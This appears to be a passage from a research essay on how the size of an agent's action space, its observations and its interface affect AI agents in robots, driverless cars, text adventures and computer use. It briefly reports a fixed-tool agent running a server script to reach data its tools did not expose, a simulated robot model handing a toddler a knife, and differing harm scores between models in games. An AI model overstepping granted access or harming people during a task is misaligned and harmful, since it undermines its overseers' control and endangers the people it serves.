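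Progress has still been fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, giving them 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines several robot benchmarks into an index, now ranks language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. The models had become better at working out what to do, since the size of the action space does not easily explain a doubling in two months on the same test.

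Observations also made a measurable difference, in the opposite direction from what the capability claim predicts. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which researchers took information away from the agent. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the agent's success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and it needed about twice as many decisions. Without a record of its earlier actions, it put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, down from all four. In the other two, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. The samples are small, but the results agree with those from ARC-AGI-3, where models also did much better when they kept their memory.

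Moving a model from text into a robot can also make it less safe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then as the controller of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't carry over to real homes. Still, the study is some of the most direct evidence for the reach claim, because only what the models could see and do changed. It also shows that a robot can be dangerous because it does its task badly.

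### Driverless cars

A car has two main controls, steering and speed. With 256 settings for each, a driver has 65,536 options (16 bits), fewer than the number of places to click on a computer screen. Driving was still not among the first jobs that AI took over, so a task with few controls can be hard to automate.

Cars could steer themselves long before they could drive without a human. The journal *No Hands Across America* describes a 1995 trip across the United States in which Pomerleau and Jochem worked the accelerator and brake while their car steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles. Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. Much of the work in those 25 years went into handling the kind of situation that made up the other 2% of the trip.

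Waymo's engineers gave its driverless cars a very large observation space to make driving easier. *Meet the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (2024) lists 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. A lidar uses laser light to measure the distance to a pedestrian directly, whereas software has to infer it from a camera image. But the sensors can't measure what a scene means, such as whether a person at the kerb is about to cross or whether a police officer's wave means stop.

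Each kind of unusual scene is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are common. An average American driver would take more than 70 years to meet a situation that occurs once in a million miles, while a large fleet meets it regularly. Driving software can't learn to handle such situations by trial and error on public roads, because an error may kill someone. Simulators help, but engineers have to think of a situation, or record one, before they can simulate it. Once the software has interpreted the scene correctly, the right action is often just to slow down or stop.

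Because fatal crashes are rare, the safety of driverless cars is also hard to prove. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 92 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more often than human drivers.

Injuries are common enough to compare over much shorter distances than deaths. In Waymo's published comparisons, its driverless cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. That is good evidence about ordinary driving, but it can't establish the death rate.

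In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a backwards-facing pickup truck that was being towed at an angle across two lanes. Minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Nobody was hurt. Waymo announced a recall of the software in February 2024 and explained that the cars had wrongly predicted how the truck would move.

Steering and braking were enough to avoid the truck, but the cars hit it because they misjudged an unusual scene. Both made the same mistake because they ran the same software, so a fault in shared software can appear across a whole fleet at once.

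Barring driverless cars from freeways would reduce their reach without changing their action space. A car has the same number of controls at 65 miles per hour as at 25, but it carries almost seven times as much kinetic energy.

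## How language models make very large action spaces searchable

Text is among the largest action spaces given to agents, with 10^100 possible commands of 20 tokens. Despite this, agents that act by writing text have advanced faster than agents that learned to press buttons or move joints from scratch, and language models now outrank purpose-built robot models on some robot benchmarks. The main reason is that a language model starts out able to predict well what people tend to write in a given situation, so it never has to search most of the space.

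### Counting commands in text adventures

Researchers measured the problem early on in text adventures like *Zork I*, where the player reads a description of a place and types a command such as "open mailbox". *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, a toolkit that connects learning agents to dozens of these games.

*Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allow about 236 billion (697⁴) four-word commands, most of them gibberish. Hausknecht and colleagues narrowed the choice with templates, patterns such as "put _ in _" with up to two blanks. *Zork I* has 237 templates, so filling the blanks with any of the 697 words gives at most about 115 million (237 × 697²) commands.

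Nearly all of those commands still do nothing. A valid command is one that the game understands and that changes the game's state. To find the valid commands, Jericho saves the game, tries each template with the objects at hand, checks whether anything in the world has changed, and restores the save. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that a typical game may have about a hundred valid commands at a given moment. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) lists the valid commands for a few consecutive moments in *Zork I*, with only 15 to 20 at each.

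| Commands in *Zork I* | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any four known words | 236 billion | 37.8 |
| Templates with any words in the blanks | 115 million | 26.8 |
| Valid at one moment, from a few examples | 15 to 20 | About 4 |

By this count, one step in *Zork I* offers about as many effective choices as an Atari joystick. But the games remained hard even with a short list of valid commands. Hausknecht and colleagues trained an agent to choose only from Jericho's list, and it earned 10.7% of the available points on average. An agent that filled in templates itself, using the list only as a training aid, earned 6.1%. Picking at random from eleven stock commands earned 1.8%.

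The length of the games explains part of this. *Zork I* takes about 400 commands to finish, so even 15 options per step allow about 10^470 sequences. Sparse rewards matter too. *9:05* has the smallest template space in the collection, at 7 million commands, and can be solved in 22 steps. But like the combination lock, it gives its only point at the very end, and every agent scored zero. The number of commands was a poor guide to which games the agents could play.

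### A language model proposes the commands

Jericho's list depends on saving the game and trying everything, which nobody can do with a company's email system. Yao and colleagues replaced the list with a language model called CALM. They made it by further training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 426 transcripts of people playing text adventures.

At each step, CALM read the latest two descriptions and the command between them, and generated 30 candidate commands. A separate network, trained by trial and error to earn points in the game, chose one of them. On 28 games that were not in the transcripts, this agent earned 9.4% of the points on average. The best earlier agent that didn't use Jericho's list earned 5.6%, and an agent that used it earned 13.0%. In eight games, though, CALM's agent beat both agents that used the list. Yao and colleagues suspect that CALM helped by leaving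 out commands that are valid but pointless, such as "throw egg at sword".

The agent needed both broad knowledge of language and some exposure to how people play. Without training on the transcripts, GPT-2 wrote commands that the games could not parse. When a copy was trained on the transcripts alone, without first learning from general text, the score fell to 6.8%. Choosing at random from CALM's 30 candidates earned just 1.8%, so the short list made the games learnable, but the agent still had to learn which candidates to choose.

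Those scores are now out of date. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 games from Infocom, the publisher of *Zork I*. The models typed their own commands, without a list of valid ones, and had up to 500 steps per game. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the checkpoints on the way to finishing a game, and 70.0% when it could read the official hint booklets. These percentages aren't comparable with Jericho's points because they measure progress differently, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's success may also come from memory, since *Playing With AI* (2026) points out that walkthroughs of *Zork* may be in the models' training data.

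Phan and colleagues describe failures that had little to do with the billions of possible commands. Models acted as if they had picked up items when they had not, or walked in circles. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed.

### Perplexity as an effective number of choices

Perplexity measures how far a language model narrows the choice of next token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the model gave the actual next token probability p, that token's surprise is −log2(p) bits. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the average surprise per token.

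A model that assigns equal probability to eight tokens has a perplexity of 8. If there are four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the average surprise is 1.75 bits and the perplexity is about 3.4, which is below 4 because the tokens are not equally likely. Adding 99,996 tokens with almost no total probability would barely change the result. Perplexity therefore estimates the effective size of the set of options, with very unlikely options adding almost nothing.

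With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible 20-token commands. At a perplexity of 2 per token, only about 2^20 of them, or roughly a million, are typical. Choosing among the typical commands takes 20 bits rather than 332, slightly fewer than choosing which pixel to click on a full screen.

The million is a rough figure. Typical commands carry most of the probability, but the model can still write any other string. Small changes in perplexity also make a big difference over 20 tokens. A perplexity of 3 gives 3.5 billion typical commands, and 1.5 gives about 3,300. Perplexity depends on context, since the next command is far easier to predict after a clear request than from a blank page. A model's perplexity on human text matches the spread of its own choices only if its probabilities are accurate.

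Yao and colleagues report that CALM had a loss of 1.98 when predicting commands in transcripts it had not seen. If that is the usual per-token average in natural logarithms, the perplexity is about 7. The copy that wasn't first trained on general text had a loss of 3.73, or a perplexity of about 42. A four-token command then has about 2,700 typical forms for CALM and 3 million for the copy, out of the roughly 6 × 10^18 that GPT-2's vocabulary allows.

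### Likely commands and correct commands

A model can have low perplexity even if none of its typical commands work. Suppose the only correct command has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of one half. Random sampling finds it about once in a million attempts. If the model instead gives one of those tokens a probability of 1 in 100,000, sampling finds the command about once in 52 billion attempts.

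CALM had this problem in *Zork I*. When the player climbs down through a trapdoor into the dark, the game warns that a monster is likely to eat them. The right command is "turn on lantern". CALM's 30 candidates included "sing", "sleep" and "turn off lamp", but not that one. The network that chose among the candidates could not pick a command missing from the list, however much it was trained.

Bad information can narrow the search in the same way. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) studied ten video games made of coloured squares, whose rules players have to discover. With only five kinds of object, there are more than 10^20 possible sets of rules. Their program kept 20 candidate sets and tested them against what happened, while a language model used written advice from earlier players to suggest which rules to consider. Human advice cut the median number of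 attempts from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program, and from 4 to 2.25 for people. But one message wrongly described green blocks as dangerous, and the person and the program that received it avoided them for their first three attempts. Other players touched green blocks five times on average in that time.

Today's agents can get around this limit because a command that is unlikely at first can become likely once the agent has read or worked out something new. *Meta-TTL* (2026) gives an example from *Balances*, a game about spells. After each attempt, the system revised a written list of commands for the next one. It had learned that a spell called "bozbar" makes an animal sprout wings, so it proposed casting it on a nearby horse and riding the horse. Few players would type that on arrival, but it follows naturally from the spell's description.

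The agent's score in *Balances* rose from 10 to 25 out of 51 points over six attempts of at most 50 steps each. Hausknecht and colleagues' agent averaged 10 points after 1.6 million training steps, even with the list of valid commands. The step limits differed, and the score of 25 comes from one session that *Meta-TTL* chose as an illustration, but neither easily explains a difference of several thousand times in the amount of experience.

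The blog post *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, from about August 2026, describes a similar process in a game its author wrote from scratch, so no walkthrough could exist. A crank in one room rotated another room two rooms away. Claude Opus 5 first guessed the crank moved the entrance hall, went to check, and dropped the idea. It then guessed the crank opened a lock, and on the way back from checking, it noticed that a passage had opened. It finished in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect game. This was one success on one person's test, and the software made the model write down and update its hypotheses.

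Good advice does not always help agents much, either. The research group Epoch AI tested agents on *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game with 21 objectives, and gave them all the strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. With that advice, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than they did by taking their own notes over ten playthroughs, and stayed well below an expert's 20. All three models, since replaced by newer ones, had plenty of general knowledge but could not turn a written strategy into good play.

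The probabilities a model assigns to actions also affect how much harm it does. Phan and colleagues added up the harm from each model's actions in the games, using labels that people had given those actions. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 could type exactly the same commands. Without hints, they made almost the same progress, 31.2% and 30.9% respectively, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7.

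### Shorter observations and longer steps

Language also reduces what an agent has to read. A full-screen image has about 50 million bits. A text version of a web page with 50 links and buttons, each described in ten tokens, has 500 tokens, or about 8,300 bits, and the agent can act on every entry. Similarly, a file listing lets an agent looking for last year's travel costs read a thousand file names and open two files, instead of reading all thousand files. This depends on people having chosen descriptive names, so an agent can easily miss an important document called "final2_new".

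Summaries similarly reduce how much of the past an agent has to consider. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its text-adventure agent a summary of the game so far, some notes from earlier games and the most recent steps. In Epoch AI's card-game test, the software condenses the record when it grows too long, and Epoch AI tells agents that they can keep specific facts only by writing notes. Any summary can omit a detail that matters later. Models can also make mistakes with the complete record available, as when Phan and colleagues found that models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook in *Zork I*.

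Language can compress time as well, because one short instruction can stand for thousands of movements. SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022, was an early demonstration. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". The system chose among them in four steps:

1. A language model estimated how likely each description was as the next step towards the user's request.
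2. A second network, trained on the robot's experience, estimated the chance that each skill would succeed from the robot's current position.
3. The system multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product.
4. It added that skill to the plan so far and repeated the process.

Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.3. If the sponge is out of reach, the second network might estimate their chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first. The second network corrects for the language model's lack of information about the robot's surroundings, but neither network can give the robot a new skill.

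Code as Policies, another Google project from 2022, replaced the fixed list with short programs. The language model wrote these programs, which called functions for finding objects and moving the arm. Because a program can contain loops and conditions, a single one could handle an instruction such as "put every red block in the bowl", however many blocks there were. This made the nominal action space much larger and the number of decisions much smaller, as Voyager later did in Minecraft.

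For the hard physical work, both systems relied on skills or functions that engineers had already built or trained, and words are a poor substitute for these. Colas and colleagues found that advice helped both people and their program least in games that depended on quick reactions and precise movement. Language simplifies planning far more than it simplifies control, which fits the uneven progress in robotics.

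### Whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour

Most leading agents now start as language models and are then trained with reinforcement learning, often on tasks that software can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. As Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with pre-trained policies would suggest, a good starting policy makes this practical because the model succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. *PriorZero* (2026) applies the approach to four Jericho games, alternating between training a language model and training a second network that predicts how the game will unfold. The language model's own play improved with each round. In these experiments, the action space for *Zork I* had 55 options rather than 115 million.

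Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new behaviour or makes it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more reliable, evaluators could forecast what a model will do after this training by letting it try many times beforehand.

One argument for the sharpening view is that a model learning from its own attempts gets no reward until one of them succeeds, so it cannot learn a solution it never produces. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

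| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Training nearly doubled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the base model did slightly better than that when it was given four attempts. When both models had 256 attempts, the trained model no longer had a lead. We would expect this if training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find.

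Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

The training apparently did more than sharpen the base model's preferences: it taught the model which choice to make at particular points. That is a kind of knowledge, even if the base model could already produce every individual solution. Making the base model favour its own likeliest solutions more strongly did not improve its results on these problems. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, reduced accuracy from 10% to 4.5%.

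Training also seems to have made the model's solutions less varied. Across 16 attempts, the trained model began its solutions in about three different ways, while the base model used almost 16. A mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), however, argues that reinforcement learning can build lines of reasoning that the base model did not have, by improving simpler steps that the model already gets right sometimes. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem needs five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to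 90%, the model solves the five-step problem 59% of the time.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right about different stages of training. Early training mostly reinforces answers the model already gives often, which can narrow the range of problems it can solve. Longer training can shift probability to choices that were initially rare but better, and the range can grow again. The two sides also partly disagree about what counts as a new solution. One that appears once in 100,000 attempts looks new to a researcher who samples 256 attempts, but not to one who samples a million.

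Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from small models and mathematics problems with known answers, so it may not carry over to the largest systems. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written those solutions down for it to copy. But OpenAI credits advances in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and does not separate their effects. The sharpening view seems well supported for short training runs on small models, but much less so as a limit on what longer training can produce.

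Sharpening alone could still make an agent much more dangerous. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake means failure, an agent that takes the right action 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. Someone solving a contest problem can make 256 attempts, but an agent that is moving money or breaking into a network may get only one.

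## How the interface changes what a computer-using agent can do

A computer usually offers several ways to do the same job. For example, a person can rename a file by clicking on it or typing a command. So researchers can keep the task and the language model the same and change only the agent's interface, the layer through which it perceives and acts. This tests the capability claim more directly than comparing games, where the task changes along with the controls.

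### One task through five interfaces

Suppose an agent has to correct the figure in cell B7 of a spreadsheet and email the file to a colleague. It could work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It could also use the page structure, a text list of the buttons, fields and labels in a window, which many programs provide for blind people's screen readers. It could write its own scripts on a command line, or it could use fixed tool calls, filling in the inputs to ready-made functions such as "update cell". It could also write a program that calls those functions.

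| Interface | Steps | What the agent observes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | Click B7, type the figure, save, open the email program, start a message, type the address, attach the file, send | A new image after each action | It clicks the cell next to B7, or attaches an old copy |
| Page structure | The same steps, picking each button or field from a list | Text such as "button: Attach file" | A button has no label, or the list omits a chart |
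| Command line | Run a script that changes the file, then a command that emails it | Printed text and a code for success or failure | The script doesn't update a total that depends on B7 |
| Fixed tool calls | Call "update cell", then "send email" | A short reply from each tool | "Send email" has no option for attachments |
| Code that calls tools | Run one program that calls both tools | Whatever the program prints | The update fails and the program emails the old file anyway |

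An agent needs about a dozen actions when using the screen but only two with the fixed tools, so it has more chances to make a mistake on the screen. But many mistakes on a screen are easy to see and undo. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes screenshots as richer feedback and command-line output as clearer feedback, and warns that commands are much harder to reverse.

The screen's main advantage is that it works with almost any software, including old programs with no other interface. The drawback, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), is that a click's effect depends on the window layout, the timing and settings the agent can't see.

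### Interfaces designed for language models

In 2024, coding agents depended heavily on interfaces designed for them. *SWE-agent* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 11% of them with an ordinary shell and 18% with special commands for searching, viewing and editing code. Removing only the file editor lowered the figure to 10.3%, slightly below the result with the ordinary shell.

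The editor let the model change several lines with one command and then displayed the result, which made mistakes easier to avoid and notice. It did not give the model a new ability, since an agent can already make any edit through an ordinary shell.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) compared code with fixed tool calls by giving 17 language models problems that required several tools. Each model acted by writing Python programs, making calls in JSON (a standard format for structured data), or making calls in plain text. Programs generally had the highest success rate and needed the fewest turns for 12 of the 17 models. A program can repeat an action or pass one tool's result directly to another tool, while an agent making fixed calls has to handle each result itself.

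Weak models gained little from writing their actions as code. The early OpenAI model text-davinci-002 solved 4.9% of the problems with code, 4.9% with JSON and 8.5% with plain text. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did best with code, at 20.7%.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *E-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models with and without the ability to execute code. When a model chose to write code, it made far fewer tool calls and was often more accurate. For the models with enough data, results on tasks where they did not use code were nearly identical in both settings, as we would expect if the code caused the improvement. Fixed JSON calls are still the most common interface in commercial agents, according to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026).

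Coding agents have since become simpler. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes a reference design from Anthropic with just two tools, a shell and a file editor, and *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell. A shell alone worked badly for GPT-4 Turbo, so its use today suggests that stronger models need less tailored interfaces. But researchers may also like simple designs because they make models easier to compare. Experiments that vary the interface of a recent model are better evidence.

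### Recent models with different interfaces

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments. It used 729 office tasks, written or adapted for three business platforms: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (company records). Four models attempted each task separately with fixed tools, a web browser and a terminal. The fixed tools came from existing free software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools.

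The researchers also gave two of the models a single general tool that could send any request to the platform's API, which other programs use to control the platform. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Interface | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools | 32.9% | 39.2% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Web browser | 72.2% | 79.9% | 73.4% | 68.9% |
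| Terminal | 72.7% | 78.7% | 73.5% | 77.5% |
| One general request tool | 73.5% | 79.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The fixed tools did badly mainly because they lacked functions the tasks required. On ServiceNow, 210 of the 330 tasks were impossible with them. On the 444 tasks that were possible with all three main interfaces, models completed 52% to 60% with fixed tools and 73% to 79% with a terminal. Much of this remaining gap came from fixed tools that could not set every field a task required.

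The general request tool did about as well as a terminal, so the terminal's advantage came mostly from unrestricted access to the platform. Although Sonnet could run any command in the terminal, 97.3% of its tool calls on ServiceNow ran curl, a standard program for sending web requests.

An agent with a short list of tools can also do more than the list suggests. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with fixed tools used one of them to create and run a script on the server, which let it reach data that none of the tools exposed directly.

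Browser and terminal agents had similar success rates but failed on different tasks. On ServiceNow, Sonnet completed 55 tasks only with the terminal and 51 only with the browser. One task was to act as another user, which the browser agent did in two clicks. The terminal agent sent a request and received a reply reporting success, but nothing changed because the setting depended on data stored in the browser.

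An agent that always chose the better interface for each task would have completed 89.1% of the ServiceNow tasks. But when Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet both interfaces, it completed only 72.1%, no more than with either one alone. Opus completed 83.0% with both, compared with 79.1% with the terminal alone and 77.6% with the browser alone. A larger action space seems to help only if the model is good at choosing which part of it to use.

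In *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of 440 desktop tasks from the screen but only 24.3% from the command line. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the researchers told the command-line agents to change files only through a prepared library of commands. This made the command line closer to the fixed tools that Bechard and colleagues tested than to their terminal, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to.

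The library could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the researchers checked. After they filled the gaps, GPT-5.5's success rate on the command line rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. This is an upper bound, because the repairs used information about how the tasks would be scored.

The two interfaces suited different jobs. Agents using the command line could create a four-page diagram directly, while those using the screen ran out of steps partway through. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 completed 61.1% of tasks using the screen, while GPT-5.5 completed 47.2% with the original commands and 41.7% with the repaired ones, so missing commands don't explain the whole difference.

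Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions for 176 of the screen tasks. It worked 21% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Knowing which menus to use was evidently not the main difficulty. The agent still had to find each control and keep track of what it had done.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, made the cleanest comparison, because they gave the same model the same operations through either interface. For example, the agent could move through a virtual building by clicking buttons on a screen or by sending text commands. Across four kinds of task, the scores differed by four points or less, and the agent scored higher with the screen on two of them. Four kinds of task are a narrow sample, but the results suggest that an interface's format affects a current model's performance much less than which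 operations it includes.

Format still affects cost and speed. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, Sonnet cost $3.29 per task with the browser and $0.56 with the terminal, because it had to read a long page description or a screenshot at every step in the browser. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents on 343 desktop tasks. Those using the screen succeeded more often, but the one using a command line was much faster.

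### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld is the best-known test of agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard. Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *OSWORLD* (April 2024) with 369 tasks, such as deleting the cookies that Amazon had saved in a browser. People completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best model tested completed 12.2%.

The later scores below come from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the same lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings as of August 7, 2026.

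| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1, the best system on the revised test | 60.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, using only the screen | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, the best overall | 90.2% |

The mouse and keyboard offered essentially the same choices throughout, so the size of the action space can't explain the rise. Changes to the test may explain some of it. Xie and colleagues stopped agents after 15 steps, while Claude Fable 5 had up to 100. XLANG Lab also fixed about 300 reported problems in July 2025, some of which had caused correct work to be marked as failed.

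Most of the improvement is probably real. XLANG Lab credited the success of the leading systems in 2025 mainly to recordings of people using computers. Finding things on the screen had been a major obstacle. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed at most 23.0% of the tasks by itself, but 53% to 56% as part of larger systems that added components such as a separate model for locating buttons. Aggarwal and Welleck note that a single model can now locate buttons itself by writing the coordinates of each click as ordinary text.

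A high score on OSWorld is only partial evidence that an agent can use a graphical interface well. Epoch AI reviewed every task and found that an agent could do about 15% of them with a terminal alone, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with scripts. About 10% had serious errors, such as a wrong answer key, and about 10% depended on live websites. Many instructions were ambiguous. The human testers were college students, some of them probably new to the software, so beating their score doesn't show that an agent is better than a skilled user.

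Most of the original tasks take a person only a few minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 longer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts from an inbox, charges from a bank account and details from an old report. A new email may change the requirements partway through. According to Epoch AI, an agent completes a task only if it passes every check, but it can earn partial credit.

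Claude Opus 4.8 used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard on both versions, but it completed 20.6% of these tasks, compared with 83.5% on the earlier version. It earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The models could generally work the controls, but they forgot requirements, missed new messages and failed to check their results.

XLANG Lab also varied how often the agent received a screenshot. When Claude Opus 4.7 could send several actions before the next screenshot, it completed 18.2% of the tasks, compared with 13.9% when it sent one at a time. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 20.6% and 18.5%. These differences amount to about five and two tasks out of 108, so they could be due to chance, but seeing the screen less often did not appear to lower the completion rate.

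Scores have risen quickly since then, but the published figures differ. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 on its *OSWorld 2.0* page at 44.33% for full completion and 77.67% with partial credit. The leaderboard site Steel lists a Snorkel run of the same model at 31.43% and 68.31%. The 44.33% matches 43 out of 97 tasks but no whole number out of the full 108, so that run probably left some tasks out.

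Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first on partial credit at 77.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel warns that some companies ran only the offline tasks or used their own software, so small differences between models mean little.

Agents given a screen do not always use it as a person would, so an interface's name is a poor guide to the actions an agent will choose. In XLANG Lab's analysis, clicks made up 27.4% of actions and terminal commands 24.7%, because an agent with a keyboard can open a terminal window. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct requests to programs. *RecreationWorld* (2026) tested four models on tasks that mix programming with use of the screen. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, relied more on the screen,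 using 49.5% of its tool calls to look at it and 23.4% to act on it.

### What happens as tools multiply

An agent with fixed tools normally reads a description of every tool before choosing one. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) gives an example in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Larger collections have exceeded 134,000 tokens. The most common errors are choosing the wrong tool and entering incorrect parameters, especially when tools have similar names.

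Accuracy usually falls as an agent's list of tools grows, but the size of the drop varies widely. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites earlier measurements of losses between 7% and 85%. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an experiment in which performance clearly declined as the number of tools rose from 1 to 11,100. It also cites experiments in which adding similar tools lowered accuracy.

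The number of options is unlikely to be the main reason agents struggle with large sets of tools. Choosing among 11,100 tools is a 13-bit choice, while clicking on a full screen is a 21-bit choice that current models handle well. Clicking may be easier because a model doesn't have to read a description of every pixel, and because neighbouring pixels usually do the same thing, while tools with similar names may do very different things.

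Bechard and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of tools is a poor predictor. The models completed 12% to 19% of tasks with ServiceNow's 83 tools and 45% to 49% with GitLab's 81. They did best with ERPNext's seven tools, completing 56% to 69%, because those tools could create, read or change almost any kind of record. The results show that two lists of almost the same length can differ greatly in usefulness, although the platforms had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool count.

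*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave tools to agents that could already use the screen, and found that the tools generally helped. Accuracy fell sharply on tasks with many available tools, but those tasks were also more complex and often required combining several tools, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from the number of tools available.

One remedy is to let the agent search for tools. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the agent starts with a search function instead of the full list. It describes what it needs, and the software compares the meaning of that request with each tool's description and returns the closest matches. The agent then calls one of them through a second function. In *Dynamic ReAct* (2025), adding more context to the tool descriptions improved search accuracy by 50%.

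Searching for tools keeps the agent's list short, but the right tool may not be on it. CALM had the same problem in *Zork I* when its 30 suggested commands did not include the one to turn on the lantern.

Calling tools from code keeps unneeded results out of an agent's context. To find the overdue invoices among a thousand, for example, the agent can write a loop that checks them all and prints only the overdue ones. It still needs a list of the available tools and what they return. Bechard and colleagues' general request tool removes the need for this list, but the model then has to rely on existing knowledge of the platform or work out its rules by trial and error.

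### Size, observations or training

The nominal size of the action space is the worst explanation for these gaps. Code and general requests give an agent vastly more options to search through than a fixed list of tools does, yet agents usually do better with them. Much of the difference depends on whether the interface includes the operations a task needs.

Observation quality explains some of the performance gaps between interfaces. The file editor in *SWE-agent* helped partly by showing the model what it had changed, and long tool lists seem to cause trouble mainly because they give the agent more to read. But for recent models, whether observations come as images or text affects cost more consistently than success.

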